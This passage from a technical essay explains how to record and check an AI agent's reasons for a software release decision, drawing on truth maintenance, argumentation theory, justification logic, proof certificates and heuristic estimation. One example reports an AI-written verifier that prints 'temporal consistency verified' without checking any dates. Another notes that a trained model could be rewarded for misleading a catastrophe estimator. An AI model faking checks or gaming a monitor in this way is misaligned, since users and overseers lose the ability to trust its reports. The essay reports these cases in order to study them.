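           version 2 is safe
             /           \
      scan route      review route
       /      \         /      \
      s        \       /        r
                \     /
                   k
```

The graph clearly shows that the routes share a premise. Someone working up the tree branch by branch could easily treat the two copies of *k* as separate facts, which produces the incorrect value of 0.965.

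Justification theory, which began with Marc Denecker's 1993 thesis on the meaning of logic programs, has used both trees and graphs. *An Infinitary and a Cyclic Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026) still relies on the theory to show how the truth or falsity of a fact follows from rules. *Exploiting Game Theory for Analysing Justifications* (Marynissen, Bogaerts and Denecker, 2020) defines both kinds of justification. The same statement can appear at many nodes in a tree-like justification but at most once in a graph-like one. Both kinds choose a single rule at each node, as McAllester's trees do, so the scan route and the review route count as two justifications.

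Marynissen and colleagues explain the difference between trees and graphs with a game. A defender supports a statement by choosing a rule for it. An opponent then picks one of that rule's premises, the defender chooses a rule for the premise, and so on, until they reach a statement that has no rules. If a statement comes up again, the defender may choose a different rule for it when the justification is a tree, but must choose the same rule when it is a graph. In the library, no statement comes up twice on one path, so trees and graphs lead to the same verdict.

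A statement can recur in its own support, as when the agent bases its conclusion "safe" on release notes into which it had copied "safe" itself. A graph can represent this circular support as two nodes that point to each other, but a tree would need an endless branch (safe, notes, safe, notes and so on), which no program can store in full. This is a practical reason to prefer graphs when rules can loop.

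In both shapes, the theory needs a policy for evaluating endless branches. Under the *well-founded* policy, a standard one in logic programming, an endless branch of positive statements counts as false, so the notes add no support. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) uses a simpler rule, that a support graph is an explanation only if it contains no cycle.

De Kleer's labels handle circular support without a special check. If "safe" and the notes supported only each other, both labels would be empty, because neither would have an environment to pass on. With the scan and review routes present, "safe" passes its two environments to the notes, the notes pass the same two back, and the update stops because nothing has changed. If *k* then fails, "safe" and the notes both lose their support. Full polynomials handle circles less well, because each trip around the circle counts as another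 derivation, which makes the counts in front of *sk* and *rk* infinite. Green and colleagues allow for this with infinite series, and keeping only minimal alternatives gives *sk* + *rk* again.

### Explaining why a conclusion does not hold

After the key fails, a user may ask why the agent no longer accepts "safe". "No route works" is a correct answer, but showing it means going through every route. It would be better to have a justification for "not safe". Justification theory builds the rules for this mechanically, by picking one premise from each rule for "safe" and denying all the premises picked. Two of the four possible picks are redundant, which leaves:

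```
not safe  ←  not k
not safe  ←  not s, not r
```

These are exactly the losses that undo the conclusion. "Not safe" here means that the listed rules do not establish "safe", so it describes the record rather than the quality of the software.

Marynissen and Bogaerts (2022), in *Tree-Like Justification Systems are Consistent*, proved that such an explanation always exists for tree-like justifications under two conditions. First, the rules for a statement and for its negation must correspond in the way just described. Second, under the policy for valuing branches, negating every statement on a branch must turn a value of true into false and the reverse. The best justification for a statement and the best one for its negation then always have opposite values, unless both are unknown. For example, if the best justification for "safe" is false, the best one for "not safe" is true.

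"Consistent" in the title has only this meaning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's assumptions are true, or even compatible with each other. In the proof, Marynissen and Bogaerts take at least one weak branch from every justification of the statement and combine the branches' negations into a justification of the opposite. In the library with a failed key, the weak branch of both routes runs through *k*, and negating it gives "not safe, because not *k*".

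The result doesn't carry over to all graphs. Marynissen and colleagues give a counterexample with four rules: *a* follows from *b*, *a* follows from *c*, and *b* and *c* each follow from *a*. They add an artificial policy under which an endless branch is false if it makes the same choice every time it returns to a statement, and unknown otherwise. A tree can alternate between *b* and *c*, so *a* is unknown, but a graph must use the same one every time, so *a* is false. In the graph, "not *a*" is also unknown instead of true.

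Marynissen and Bogaerts left the general question for graphs open, but Marynissen and colleagues had already shown that finite graphs are consistent under all the main policies from logic programming. In practice, a team that uses one of those policies can store graphs and still explain why a conclusion is missing. The 2022 theorem mostly helps people who invent new policies, since they no longer need a long proof for each one.

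### What complete labels cost

Labels make questions quick to answer because the system has done the work in advance, but that work can be extensive. For example, an application might ship only if 20 libraries are safe, each with its own key, scan and review. If every library's label has two environments, the label for "ship" must cover every combination, which makes 2²⁰ or 1,048,576 environments, none of them redundant.

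The same information fits into a product of 20 short factors, each of the form (*s* + *r*)*k*. Grädel and Tannen point out that such an expression grows in proportion to the number of factors, while multiplying it out doubles the number of terms with each factor. To test a particular loss, a program sets the failed assumptions to zero and evaluates the factors. However, the factored form does not provide a ready-made list of every combination that would be enough to ship.

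*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) describes a compromise in which the system can replace a long label with one new assumption that stands for the whole conclusion. In the shipping example, "library 7 is safe" would become an assumption, and the label for "ship" would shrink to a single environment with 20 members. To answer a question, the system first works out which of these new assumptions follow from the assumptions in the question.

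They compared it with de Kleer's program on two physics problems. For a mechanical linkage, the average number of environments per label fell from 9.91 to 1.46, the total number of environments from 4,270 to 810, and the running time from 480 seconds to 244. For a smaller problem, about liquid flowing between two containers, the running time fell only from 36.4 seconds to 33.5.

Those figures also show that ordinary labels can stay far below the worst case. The linkage problem had 24 assumptions, which allow almost 17 million combinations, but De Kleer's program needed only 4,270. De Kleer had argued that the method was practical even with a thousand assumptions, because small nogoods rule out most combinations before the system has to build them. That argument probably applies less to software releases, because twenty unrelated libraries rarely contradict one another and so produce few nogoods.

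A single update can also be hard. In *NP-complete Problems on Label Updating Calculation in ATMS*, Furuya and Miyano (1992) proved that deciding whether a new justification gives its conclusion any consistent environment is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

A label update can encode 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variable settings. Each setting becomes an assumption, and the two settings of a variable form a nogood. Each clause becomes a statement whose label lists the three settings, any one of which satisfies it. If a new justification requires all these statements, its conclusion has a consistent environment exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

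Furuya and Miyano proved the same for the more ordinary question of whether a new justification adds any environment that doesn't contain one already in the label. This question is NP-complete even without nogoods. In a large record, it can therefore be hard for the agent to tell a new route to "safe" from a longer version of an old one. A language model could write a label directly without this computation, but the label would not be guaranteed to be complete.

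These are worst cases, and a record with three assumptions is too small to approach them. A single what-if question also doesn't need a label, because a program can answer it from the justifications in time proportional to their total size, as DeCoste and Collins note. For a large record, it therefore makes sense to store justifications for every conclusion and compute labels only for the few, such as the release, where someone needs the full list of alternatives.

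## How a justification differs from a proof

A correct proof from true axioms cannot have a false conclusion, but a justification with true premises can. An entry such as "safe, from *s* and *k*, by the scan rule" resembles a line of a proof because it lists premises, a conclusion and the rule that connects them. However, version 2 could pass its scan, carry a valid signature and still have a flaw.

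Many familiar kinds of reasoning justify a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, someone who sees a grey-looking wall has good reason to think the wall is grey, even though perception is fallible. Philosophers long held that good reasoning had to be deductively valid, which would have made every entry based on such reasoning a mistake. Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning* that they abandoned this view after the 1960s, once they recognized that these kinds of reasoning do justify their conclusions.

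### Monotonicity

Reasoning is *monotonic* if adding premises never removes a consequence. Sartor's *Argumentation in AI and law* defines this as the property that whatever follows from a set of premises S₀ also follows from S₀ combined with any further set S₁.

Proofs are monotonic because each one is a finite list of lines, and every line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Adding a new premise changes none of those lines, so the list is still a proof.

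The release decision is different, because adding the premise "an advisory is open" removes it even though every earlier premise is still there. Sartor has a parallel example from criminal law, written in the programming language Prolog. A program concludes that there was murder if there was an intentional killing and it cannot establish a justification such as self-defence. The release rule in the same form would be:

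```
release  ←  safe, not advisory
```

Here "not" means that every attempt to derive an advisory from the stored information fails.

Writing the exception into the rule as an ordinary premise, like de Kleer's assumption *n* ("no advisory is open"), makes the rule deductive. Researchers in AI and law argued over whether to do this everywhere. Supporters of deduction wanted to revise every affected rule whenever a new exception came up. Their opponents wanted to stay close to the language of the law, which states general rules and exceptions separately.

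For the library, the rewritten rule makes the step from "safe" and *n* to "release" monotonic, so "release" still follows even if someone records an open advisory but forgets to delete *n*. The agent never had a proof of *n*, only a search that found no advisory. Rewriting the rule therefore moves the uncertainty from the step to a premise. This is often useful because the premise is then visible in the record, but it works only for exceptions that somebody has thought of.

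### Four points of comparison

| | Proof | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| What a step guarantees | If the premises are true, so is the conclusion | If the premises are true, the conclusion is reasonable to accept unless something else counts against it |
| What new information can do | Cast doubt on an axiom, but not break a step | Cast doubt on a premise, break a step or oppose the conclusion |
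| What a checker can decide | Whether every step follows the rules | Whether the record is complete and well formed, but usually not whether the reasons are good enough |
| Whether two opposed items can both be in good order | Only if the axioms contradict each other | Yes |

Losing a premise undermines both a justification and a proof. Sartor distinguishes the validity of an inference, which concerns only the connection between premises and conclusion, from its soundness, which also requires acceptable premises. If the publisher revokes the key, any argument or proof that used *k* becomes unsound. Unlike a proof, a justification can also fail while all its premises remain true.

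The last row of the table matters most for record-keeping. Suppose a second outside reviewer, as competent as the first, concludes that version 2 is unsafe. Both reviewers can report their findings accurately and apply sensible standards. If two correct proofs reached opposite conclusions, mathematicians would have to repair their axioms, but nothing is wrong with a record that contains both reviews. Sartor says that a set of axioms must be consistent, whereas a base for argument can contain conflicting reasons, along with reasons for preferring one to another.

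### Two kinds of defeater

Pollock calls a reason *prima facie* if it creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion that further information can overcome. Information that overcomes the presumption is a *defeater*. The standard example involves something that looks red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces it to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, and Pandžić (2022) uses a table for the object in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*.

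You see a table that looks red and infer that it is red. Then you learn that the room has red lighting. This gives you reason to doubt that the table's appearance indicates its colour, but no reason to think it is some other colour, since red tables also look red in red light. The fact about the lighting is an *undercutting* defeater. If you learn instead that the factory painted the table white, you have a reason to believe that it is not red. That fact is a *rebutting* defeater, which Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* defines as a reason for denying the conclusion.

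A working attack on version 2 would rebut "safe". The discovery that the scanner used an old database undercuts the scan route. *s* is still true, because the scan did pass, but the pass is no longer a good reason to call the version safe. Deleting *s* would give the right result for "safe" but make the record wrong about what happened.

The two kinds of defeater belong in different places in a justification tree. An undercutter applies to one step, so if it defeats the scan route, the review route still supports "safe". A rebutter applies to the conclusion and opposes both routes, so someone has to weigh it against them. An agent that recorded both simply as "evidence against version 2" would lose this distinction.

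An advisory undercuts the justification for the release because the release rule no longer applies. If the team also treated the advisory as evidence of a flaw, it would rebut the conclusion "safe".

Researchers disagree about whether undercutting is a separate kind of attack. In ASPIC+, a widely used framework for building arguments, an undercutter makes a rule inapplicable. Supporters of assumption-based argumentation, another framework, treat undercutting as an attack on a hidden assumption. Pandžić thinks the two accounts describe the same conflict at different levels of detail, and that seems right for the library. The team could add an assumption *d*, "the scanner's database is current", to the scan route. The label of "safe" would then be {{*s*, *k*, *d*}, {*r*, *k*}}, and an outdated database would remove *d*.

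### Which arguments stand

A defeater is an argument, and something else may defeat it. *Structured argumentation* is a family of methods that build arguments from premises and rules, identify which arguments attack which, and calculate which to accept. Koons (2021) gives one of Pollock's conditions in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*: an argument is undefeated exactly when everything it is built on is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.

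Suppose the agent has only the scan route and receives three arguments in turn:

- A: The scan passed and the key is valid, so version 2 is safe.
- B: The scanner's database was two years old, so the pass does not show that version 2 is safe.
- C: The report of an old database came from a faulty monitoring tool, so it does not show that the database was old.

With only A on file, A is undefeated. B then defeats it. When C arrives, nothing attacks it, so C is undefeated, B is defeated and A is undefeated again. C contains no evidence about version 2 and restores "safe" only by defeating B, so the agent should not have deleted A when B arrived.

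The two opposed reviews are harder, because each attacks the other. Pollock's rule allows two assignments, one in which the favourable review is undefeated and the other defeated, and one with the reverse. Pollock counts an argument as *warranted* only if it is undefeated in every assignment, so neither review is warranted and the agent should withhold judgment.

Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory, which Pandžić adapts, works with sets of arguments. A set is *admissible* if none of its members attack each other and, whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The opposed reviews give two preferred extensions, one for each verdict. Further arguments can sometimes break such a tie. In the models Sartor describes, a program can also construct an argument that one review should prevail,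 for instance because that reviewer read the source code and the other only ran it.

Undercutting can also settle a conflict. Pandžić works through the version of the table example in which the table looks red, the room has red lighting and the factory colour is white. The reasons for "red" and "not red" rebut each other, which on its own would leave a tie. But the red lighting undercuts the reason for "red" and nothing undercuts the other reason, so the only preferred extension contains "the table is not red".

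An argument can even defeat itself. In another of Pollock's examples, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, which would normally be good evidence that it is pink. But Robert has a phobia that makes his reports unreliable whenever a pink elephant is near. Anyone who concludes from his report that the elephant is pink loses the reason for believing it. Under Pollock's rules, such an argument is defeated outright.

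### Justification logic

Argumentation methods generally treat an argument as separate from the statements it is about, whereas *justification logic* puts the reason into the formula. In this logic, t:F means "t is a justification for F", where t is a term that can have parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) traces the idea to a 1938 lecture by Kurt Gödel, which was not published until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had independently developed the first system of this kind, the Logic of Proofs, in which t stands for a mathematical proof.

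Three axioms matter here:

```
Application    u:(F → G) → (t:F → [u·t]:G)
Sum            t:F → [t + u]:F    and    u:F → [t + u]:F
Factivity      t:F → F
```

Under the application axiom, if u justifies "if F then G" and t justifies F, then the combined term u·t justifies G. Applying it twice gives the scan route:

```
1.  u : (s → (k → safe))     u backs the scan rule
2.  x : s                    x backs the scan result
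3.  y : k                    y backs the key's validity
4.  [u·x] : (k → safe)       from 1 and 2
5.  [[u·x]·y] : safe         from 4 and 3
```

The last term is a compact form of the justification tree for the scan route, since it shows what the agent combined and in what order. If v backs the review rule and z backs *r*, the term for the review route is [v·z]·y.

Under the sum axiom, a justification remains a justification when more material is added to it. The encyclopedia entry compares this to a two-volume book, where the set justifies any statement that one volume justifies. The sum looks like the one in the provenance polynomial *sk* + *rk*, but it means something weaker. Each term of the polynomial is enough to support "safe" by itself. In justification logic, the scan route plus the changelog still justifies "safe", although the changelog contributes nothing.

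Proofs differ from fallible reasons in being factive, meaning that if t is a proof of F, then F is true. (By Löb's theorem, though, a formal system can prove "if F is provable in this system, then F" only when it can already prove F.) The scan route is not factive, because a passing scan and a valid key do not guarantee safety. The basic versions of justification logic leave out the factivity axiom, so they can represent reasons that fall short of proof.

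Keeping reasons separate also lets the logic represent good and bad reasons for the same conclusion. In a well-known example, a driver passes through an area full of fake barns, none of them red, and sees a real red barn. In that area, "it looks like a barn" is a poor reason to believe it is a barn, but "it looks like a red barn" is a good one. An ordinary logic of knowledge has a single operator for "the driver knows", so it seems to imply that the driver knows there is a red barn but does not know there is a barn. Justification logic gives the two reasons different terms, and only one of them amounts to knowledge. Likewise, the conclusion "safe" can have both a good reason, the sound review, and a bad one, the worthless scan.

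Removing factivity leaves the logic monotonic, because the other axioms still provide no way for new information to cancel a justification. Pandžić adds a way to do this. If t justifies F, the agent may adopt u·t as a reason for G by assuming that u justifies "if F then G", provided nothing it knows rules out that assumption. The assumption is the step's *warrant*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It is not one of the agent's established facts, but its label u stays in the term u·t.

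An undercutter is then a reason to deny that u justifies the conditional. It defeats any reason whose term contains u, unless the undercutter is itself defeated. If the scan rule fails, a program can find the affected reasons by searching their terms for u, which would return [u·x]·y but not [v·z]·y. The sum axiom no longer holds in general, because the added material might be a defeater, just as the second volume of the encyclopedia might contain a correction to the first.

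Pandžić also shows how to spell out what a warrant rests on. For the table, one possible basis is "if the table were not red, it would not look red". For the scan rule, the equivalent is "if version 2 were unsafe, the scan would have failed". Few security engineers would agree to that, so it may be worth writing out the warrant for any important rule.

### Certificates and small checkers

A checker can decide whether a proof is correct, so it does not matter who produced the proof. George Necula's *proof-carrying code*, published in 1997, applies this to software. As Bowers and Ludäscher describe it in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, the producer ships a program with a machine-checkable proof that the program is safe in some defined sense. The recipient runs a small, trusted proof checker and does not have to trust the producer.

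With a signing key, by contrast, the agent still has to trust the publisher. If version 2 came with a proof that it never reads memory outside its own area, the agent could rely on that proof without *k*, even if a stranger had supplied it. But the proof would establish only that property, so version 2 could still send a user's passwords to the wrong server.

A *certificate* is any piece of evidence that makes an answer easy to check. Bowers and Ludäscher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. It first wrote a program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781, which left a sceptic having to trust the program. It then produced a certificate with two parts, the factorization N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a number called a witness, a = 46,305,020. To check it, one confirms that:

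- a raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by N; and
- a raised to the power (N − 1)/p does not leave remainder 1, for each of the prime factors p = 2, 3, 5 and 251.

For example, with N = 7 and witness 3, N − 1 is 6, which is 2 × 3. The number 3⁶ = 729 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, while 3³ = 27 leaves 6 and 3² = 9 leaves 2. The powers of 3 therefore go through all six nonzero remainders (3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1) before repeating. If some power of the witness leaves remainder 1, no power of it can share a factor greater than 1 with N. The remainders therefore share no such factor with 7 either, and they include every number from 1 to 6, so 7 is prime.

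When the user asked why such a certificate proves anything, Claude explained the theory in words and then wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude used the same approach to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that the proof was roughly 17 million lines of code with no explanatory paper, and that two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. No person could have read it in that time. Readers still have to trust the checker and trust that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

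### Separating generation from verification

At a workshop in December 2025, Bowers and Ludäscher presented TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results), a proposal to require AI systems in general to return an answer with an *evidence structure* that others can check without trusting the model. The form of the evidence depends on the field. In mathematics it is a proof or certificate, and in law it is a map of arguments and counterarguments.

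In the proposed workflow, language models plan what evidence to seek, choose the most promising form of evidence, and produce answers with evidence. A judge then scores the results. If the score is too low, another model looks for gaps and the process starts again. Otherwise, the user examines the evidence, runs outside tools if necessary, and accepts or rejects it. The judge can be the Lean compiler if the evidence is a proof. For a legal argument, the gap-finding model would work from standard questions, such as whether the present case is relevantly similar to a cited precedent.

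The legal example is a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights tester could sue a hotel over its booking website without intending to stay there. The AI read 164 pages from four briefs and produced a graph of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 support relations. The user then asked for a program to verify the graph, and the AI wrote one that checks that every attack and support relation connects arguments that exist.

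The program also reports "temporal consistency verified", but the code never compares dates. It prints the message once for each attack, whatever the graph contains. Its list of filing dates puts the disability organizations' brief before the tester's, although they filed it a week later. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and decide whether to trust it, and a reader who does so should not rely on this check. The user could run the test separately, but it was not independent, because the same model produced both the test and the evidence.

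Even a well-written program of this kind would not do the hard part, which is checking whether one legal argument really answers another. That depends on what the briefs and precedents mean, and a lawyer would need a long time to check all 52 attacks. Bowers and Ludäscher argue that checking evidence is usually much easier than producing it. This is clearly true for the prime number, but much less certain for the legal graph. The AI also counted 19 arguments on one side and 21 on the other and took this as a sign of a close case, although in Pollock's and Dung's methods a single undefeated objection can outweigh any number of arguments. TAIR is a proposal, and its full workflow has yet to be implemented and evaluated.

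A certificate also differs from a provenance record. The witness for N works equally well whether the model calculated, copied or guessed it. TAIR therefore helps a user decide whether to accept an answer, but verifying the answer does not show how the model reached it.

### Heuristic arguments

Some arguments can be overturned even though almost all their steps are deductive. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies arguments whose only non-deductive step is to treat two things as independent when nothing is known about how they are related.

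One of their examples is about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N.

Further arguments revise this estimate. Apart from 2, every prime x is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime x above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being a multiple of 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of 15/16 for the prime 5 and 35/36 for the prime 7.

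| Relations taken into account | Estimate, as a multiple of N/(ln N)² |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2.00 |
| Also by 3 | 1.50 |
| Also by 5 | 1.41 |
| Also by 7 | 1.37 |
| By all primes | 1.32 |

Each correction undercuts, in Pollock's sense, a presumption of independence, and it also supplies a better figure. An undercutter for a security scan would not normally supply one.

A revision can also completely overturn a conclusion. The original argument works just as well for x and x + 1, where it gives probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, and not the possibility that someone will notice a relation the argument missed.

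The library's figure of 0.931 has a similar weakness because it depends on the scan and the review being independent. If the review can be right only when the scan is, the review adds nothing to the probability, and the figure falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Christiano and colleagues show the same kind of error in a small logic circuit where two parts share an input. Treating every part as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1, but the true value is 2/8.

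Christiano and colleagues want a program that handles such arguments as systematically as a proof checker handles proofs. A proof checker takes a statement and a candidate proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. Their proposed *heuristic estimator* would take a statement and any number of arguments, since no single argument settles the question, and would always give a best guess. They list six properties it should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, proofs should constrain its estimates, and repeating an argument should not change them.

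No estimator can guarantee that every valid argument will improve its estimate. Suppose A, B and C can each be +1 or −1. With no other information, the best guess for their sum is 0. If someone then proves that A is +1, the guess rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the guess further from it. A person can therefore mislead the estimator by choosing which true arguments to present. A software publisher could mislead an agent that weighs the publisher's reasons in the same way.

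These arguments are still useful, because good estimates are much easier to find than proofs. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and thought they could find a convincing heuristic argument for over 75% of them, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. Twin primes show the difference in difficulty. According to *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), an interview in Chinese, OpenAI researcher Weijie Su used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous record was 246, and in September 2026 Su still considered a proof for a gap of 2 far off.

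Later work has moved towards neural networks. Neyman's 2024 thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calls the subject "deductive estimation", and Neyman found little earlier work that tried to formalize its rules. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote the 2022 paper, then adopted a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. Random sampling is poor at finding rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas an argument from the structure of the system can sometimes do it quickly.

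The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the Alignment Research Center's *matching sampling principle*, a conjecture that a method based on a system's structure should be able to estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. Researchers at the center have been testing the idea on small networks with random weights. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The estimate would need to hold up against misleading arguments, since training would reward the model for anything that lowered the number, including a relation the estimator had missed.

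## The assumptions left unchecked at the base

The library agent's justification tree gives no reason for accepting the signing key as valid, because *k* is at the base. The agent could add a reason, such as the package registry listing the key as current, but then the registry's list would be at the base, with no reason to support it.

### The regress of reasons

According to an ancient argument, usually credited to the sceptic Agrippa, a chain of reasons must go on forever, return to a statement it has already used, or stop at a statement with no reason behind it. Philosophers call this the *regress problem*. The sceptics thought that none of the three options could justify anything, but modern philosophers have defended all of them. Infinitists accept an endless chain as long as a further reason is always available. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as parts of a web.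 Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, perhaps those about present experience, need no support from others.

The chains of justification in a stored record must end, because files are finite and truth maintenance systems rule out circular justifications. This doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether justification itself must end. A foundationalist's basic beliefs need no further reason, whereas the assumption *k* is at the base only because the agent stored no reason for it.

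### Foundations and coherence theories

A program could also keep its conclusions and discard the reasons for them. Researchers in *belief revision*, the study of how a set of beliefs should change, have argued over whether that is acceptable. On a *foundations* theory, a program should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it, as in Doyle's systems. On a *coherence* theory, a belief's origin doesn't matter, and the program should keep its beliefs consistent while changing as few of them as it can.

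The best-known coherence theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a program's beliefs as a set that includes all their logical consequences, and it lays down postulates for changing the set. Some of them require that when the program gives up a statement p that isn't a logical truth, the remaining beliefs don't imply p and include nothing new. If p was not in the set, nothing changes. Adding p back must restore everything that was lost.

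Suppose the agent has only the scan route, and the publisher revokes the key. The agent must give up *k*, but the postulates don't require it to give up "safe", since "safe" doesn't imply *k*. An agent that changed as little as possible could therefore keep believing that version 2 is safe with nothing left to support that belief.

Gärdenfors answered this kind of objection in 1990 with *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of statements by how reluctant the program is to give them up. When the program gives up p, the ranking decides which other beliefs q it keeps:

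```
q survives the removal of p   exactly when   "p or q" ranks above p
```

Here the result depends on the rank of the statement "the key is valid or version 2 is safe". If the agent's only grounds for this statement depend on the key, it should rank no higher than *k*, and the agent gives up "safe". If another team had built version 2 from source and examined it without using the key, the statement should rank higher than *k*, and the agent keeps "safe". The ranking can thus serve as a justification, but it is hard to see how anyone would set it correctly without knowing where "safe" came from.

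The case for coherence is partly that it doesn't require people to keep track of their reasons. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that people seldom remember their reasons and would clutter their minds if they tried. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told participants, at random, that they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. They then revealed that the feedback was made up, but participants still tended to rate their own ability in line with it. On Harman's reading, people like these have lost track of what the belief was based on, and it is unreasonable for a theory to require them to remember.

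However, software can store its reasons with little overhead, and an agent about to publish a package should not behave like those participants. Doyle replied to Gärdenfors in 1992 that the foundations and coherence approaches differ less than their names suggest, since reason maintenance systems also try to disturb as few beliefs as possible. The foundations side has the better case for conclusions like "safe", but the coherence theorists have a point about the base itself. When the scan report and the review name different builds, there are no deeper reasons to consult, so someone has to decide which document to give up first.

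### Kinds of base assumption

The agent wrote down *s*, *k* and *r*, but "safe" depends on more than those three. The other assumptions are easier to find when sorted by kind:

| Kind | In the library example | What loses its support if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Observation or testimony | The scan passed | The scan route |
| Rule of inference | A clean scan and a valid key make a version safe | The scan route, and every other library cleared by that rule |
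| Identity and version | The file scanned is the file to be published | The scan route, although *s* is still true of some file |
| Absence of contrary evidence | No advisory is open | The release, but not "safe" |
| Completeness of the record | The agent left out no failed scan | Possibly both routes, though every entry is true |
| Software and hardware | The scanner, the record store and the processor worked | Anything, including later checks |

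To the agent, *s*, *k* and *r* are all testimony, since it did none of the scanning, key management or reviewing. It can check some of them more fully than others. It can run the scanner again on the same file, but rereading the review only confirms what the reviewer wrote.

The agent can also store a rule as an assumption, as it could the state of the scanner's database. If *w* stands for "a clean scan and a valid key make a version safe", the scan route's support set becomes {*s*, *k*, *w*}. Lewis Carroll showed in an 1895 dialogue why nobody can do this for every rule. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that the first two imply it. The Tortoise then asks for a fourth, that the first three imply it, and so on. The agent likewise needs a rule to get from *s*, *k* and *w* to "safe", and it has to use that rule without listing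 it as an assumption.

The assumption that every entry refers to the same file is easier to overlook. The tree uses "version 2" for the file the scanner read, the file the reviewer read and the file the registry will receive. Storing a hash of the file with each entry would show whether they match. A finding of no advisories also rests on a hidden assumption, because some programs return the same empty list when the database has no advisory and when the connection fails.

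As with the company's unlogged email, nobody can tell from the record alone whether it is complete. If the agent scanned version 2 five times and stored only the one scan that passed, everything in the tree would still be true. Faults in the system can also be invisible in the record, such as when a cache returns an old answer that is mistaken for new output from the model.

### How Lean lists its assumptions

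Computer-checked mathematics leaves fewer assumptions unchecked than almost any other kind of record, and its practitioners have written most of those assumptions down. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the most popular such system among mathematicians, lets people write in a rich notation and translates it into a much simpler core language. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the result, so users don't have to trust the software that found or translated the proof.

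Lean has three standard axioms, which are its equivalent of base assumptions:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, one may take a member of it.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation sorts things into groups, related things belong to the same group.

Users can declare additional axioms in Lean, which cannot check whether they are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives the example of an axiom that asserts a false proposition, which allows a one-line proof that 2 = 5.

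In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof relies on, including those used only in earlier results. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows check marks beside a finished theorem even if the proof uses an earlier result with a hole in it. Authors mark such holes with `sorry`, which appears in the list as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Proofs can also use compiled code for a long calculation, which is faster than using the kernel but means relying on the compiler. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation, so the list shows at least this assumption about software.

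The list of axioms supports one proof of a theorem, but it isn't necessarily a minimal support set for the theorem. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a short proof about even numbers relies on two of Lean's three standard axioms in version 4.35.0 and on all three in 4.36.0, although nobody had edited the file. The newer release finds a different proof of a small supporting fact, and that proof uses `Classical.choice`.

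It also omits the rules of the logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in these assumptions, but nobody has proved Lean's logic consistent from weaker ones.

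### When the checker is wrong

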